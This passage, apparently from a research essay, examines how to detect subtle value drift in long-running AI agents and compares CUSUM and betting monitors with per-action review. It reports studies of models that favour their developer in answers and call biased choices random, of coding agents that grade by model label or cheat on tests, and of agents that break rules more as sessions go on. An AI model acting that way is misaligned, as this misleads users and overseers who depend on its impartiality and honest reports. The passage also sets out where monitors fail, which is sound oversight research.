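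This kind of audit compares two fixed models, but an agent's notes may gradually change its behaviour. The audit also needs a score for the behaviour being tested, and Richter and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a good one for some important behaviours, such as deception. In later work on monitoring by betting, a program can learn what to measure as the data arrive.

Li monitored a judge model for changes with a betting test, using fixed human-scored items for comparison. The test gave false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and detected 83% to 100% of the changes, depending on dataset and type of change. An ordinary significance test, repeated on a rolling window, gave false alarms in 67% to 75% of unchanged streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM, controlled false alarms once calibrated but missed a subtle shift towards leniency that the betting test usually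 detected. That shift is one of the closest tested equivalents to the purchasing agent's bias, though it occurred in a judge's scores.

*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) applies the same fixed-reference principle to agents. Each of its three 1,000-step runs gradually changed either the tools an agent used, how it delegated work or the context it worked in. A rule checker flagged none of the steps, while a measure of deviation from a frozen record of normal behaviour kept growing. A conventional anomaly detector did worse in two of the runs because drifted behaviour got into its reference, which made its reading fall again.

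### Why this is not yet evidence about value drift

An agent's accuracy and its values can change independently, so falling accuracy, unsafe text and broken runs are poor measures of bias. The purchasing agent, for instance, is biased but fills every order competently. The chart in the multi-agent simulation tracked answers to factual questions, and Hodoscope found agents cheating on tests, neither of which is a slight preference. Studies of goal drift come closer to measuring values, and Saebo and colleagues found that coding agents tended to break rules more often as a session went on. But they measured how far the agents drifted, not how soon a monitor would notice.

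The most relevant evidence on values comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI bubble a lower probability of bursting when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the user was considering one in OpenAI. In another test, users asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activities they had said they preferred, and mostly presented the choice as random.

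Agents showed similar biases. Coding agents graded texts that all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code graded texts labelled "Claude Opus 3" higher than texts labelled "GPT-4o", and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

Betley and colleagues describe many of these biases as small and point out that a single answer can't reveal them. They found the biases by comparing many answers, which supports the case for accumulating evidence. However, the biases were present from the start of each test, and nobody ran a detector on a stream of decisions to see how long it would take to find them.

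A reviewer can sometimes recognise a stronger preference in a single transcript. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read transcripts one at a time and scored how far an assistant had tailored its answer to a preference hinted at in its context. When one transcript had a tailored answer and another didn't, the tailored one got the higher score 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow bell curves, that is a shift of about 0.8σ, and averaging about 16 transcripts would be enough to detect it with 5% error rates. With a shift of 0.1σ, the tailored transcript would get the higher score only 53% of the time.

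Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model, but they tested a fixed set of separate decisions. No published study appears to have planted a small bias in the values of a long-running agent and measured how long a monitor takes to find it.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could run this experiment with a purchasing agent that keeps notes from one order to the next. They would first have to find two supplier names that the unmodified agent chooses equally often. Each order would then offer two nearly tied products, and a random draw would decide which one carries the favoured supplier's name. As in a name-swap test, an agent that ignores names would have exactly a 50% chance of choosing that supplier on each order. The random draw also means that a stale price list couldn't produce a run of orders for the same supplier.

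After 2,000 orders, they would switch to a version of the model they had trained to lean slightly towards the supplier, and continue for another 3,000. They would also need to measure that version's lean separately, using about 10,000 test orders to estimate the supplier's share to within one percentage point. To test a value instead of a brand preference, they could replace the supplier's name with a "low-carbon" label and tell the agent to ignore the label.

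A yes-or-no CUSUM would track which supplier won each order. For comparison, a judge model would read each order and the agent's reasoning, and raise an alarm if any single order looked suspicious enough. The researchers would set both alarm limits so that 5% of unbiased 5,000-order runs produce a false alarm. The table shows what theory predicts if the CUSUM is tuned for a lean of 0.1σ and the judge's scores follow a bell curve that shifts by the size of the lean.

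| Lean | Supplier's share of orders | Runs the CUSUM detects within 3,000 orders | CUSUM's average delay, with no cutoff | Runs per-action review detects within 3,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05σ | 52% | 37% | 5,200 orders | 4% |
| 0.1σ | 54% | 95% | 1,500 orders | 5% |
| 0.2σ | 58% | over 99% | 580 orders | 7% |
| 1σ | 84% | over 99% | 110 orders | 81% |

Per-action review would do much better than this if the agent wrote down its preference, but nobody can calculate in advance how often it would do so. The training might also produce a bias that fades or appears only with certain products, and the CUSUM would take longer to detect either kind.

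Twenty runs for each size of lean would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 95% from one of 5%. Checking the false-alarm rate takes more runs, since even 200 unbiased runs would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points. In a further 20 runs, the lean could build up through the agent's notes, without retraining. These runs would be closest to how value drift might happen in practice. The total would be 300 runs and 1.5 million orders, costing about $15,000 if each order costs one cent to generate and review.
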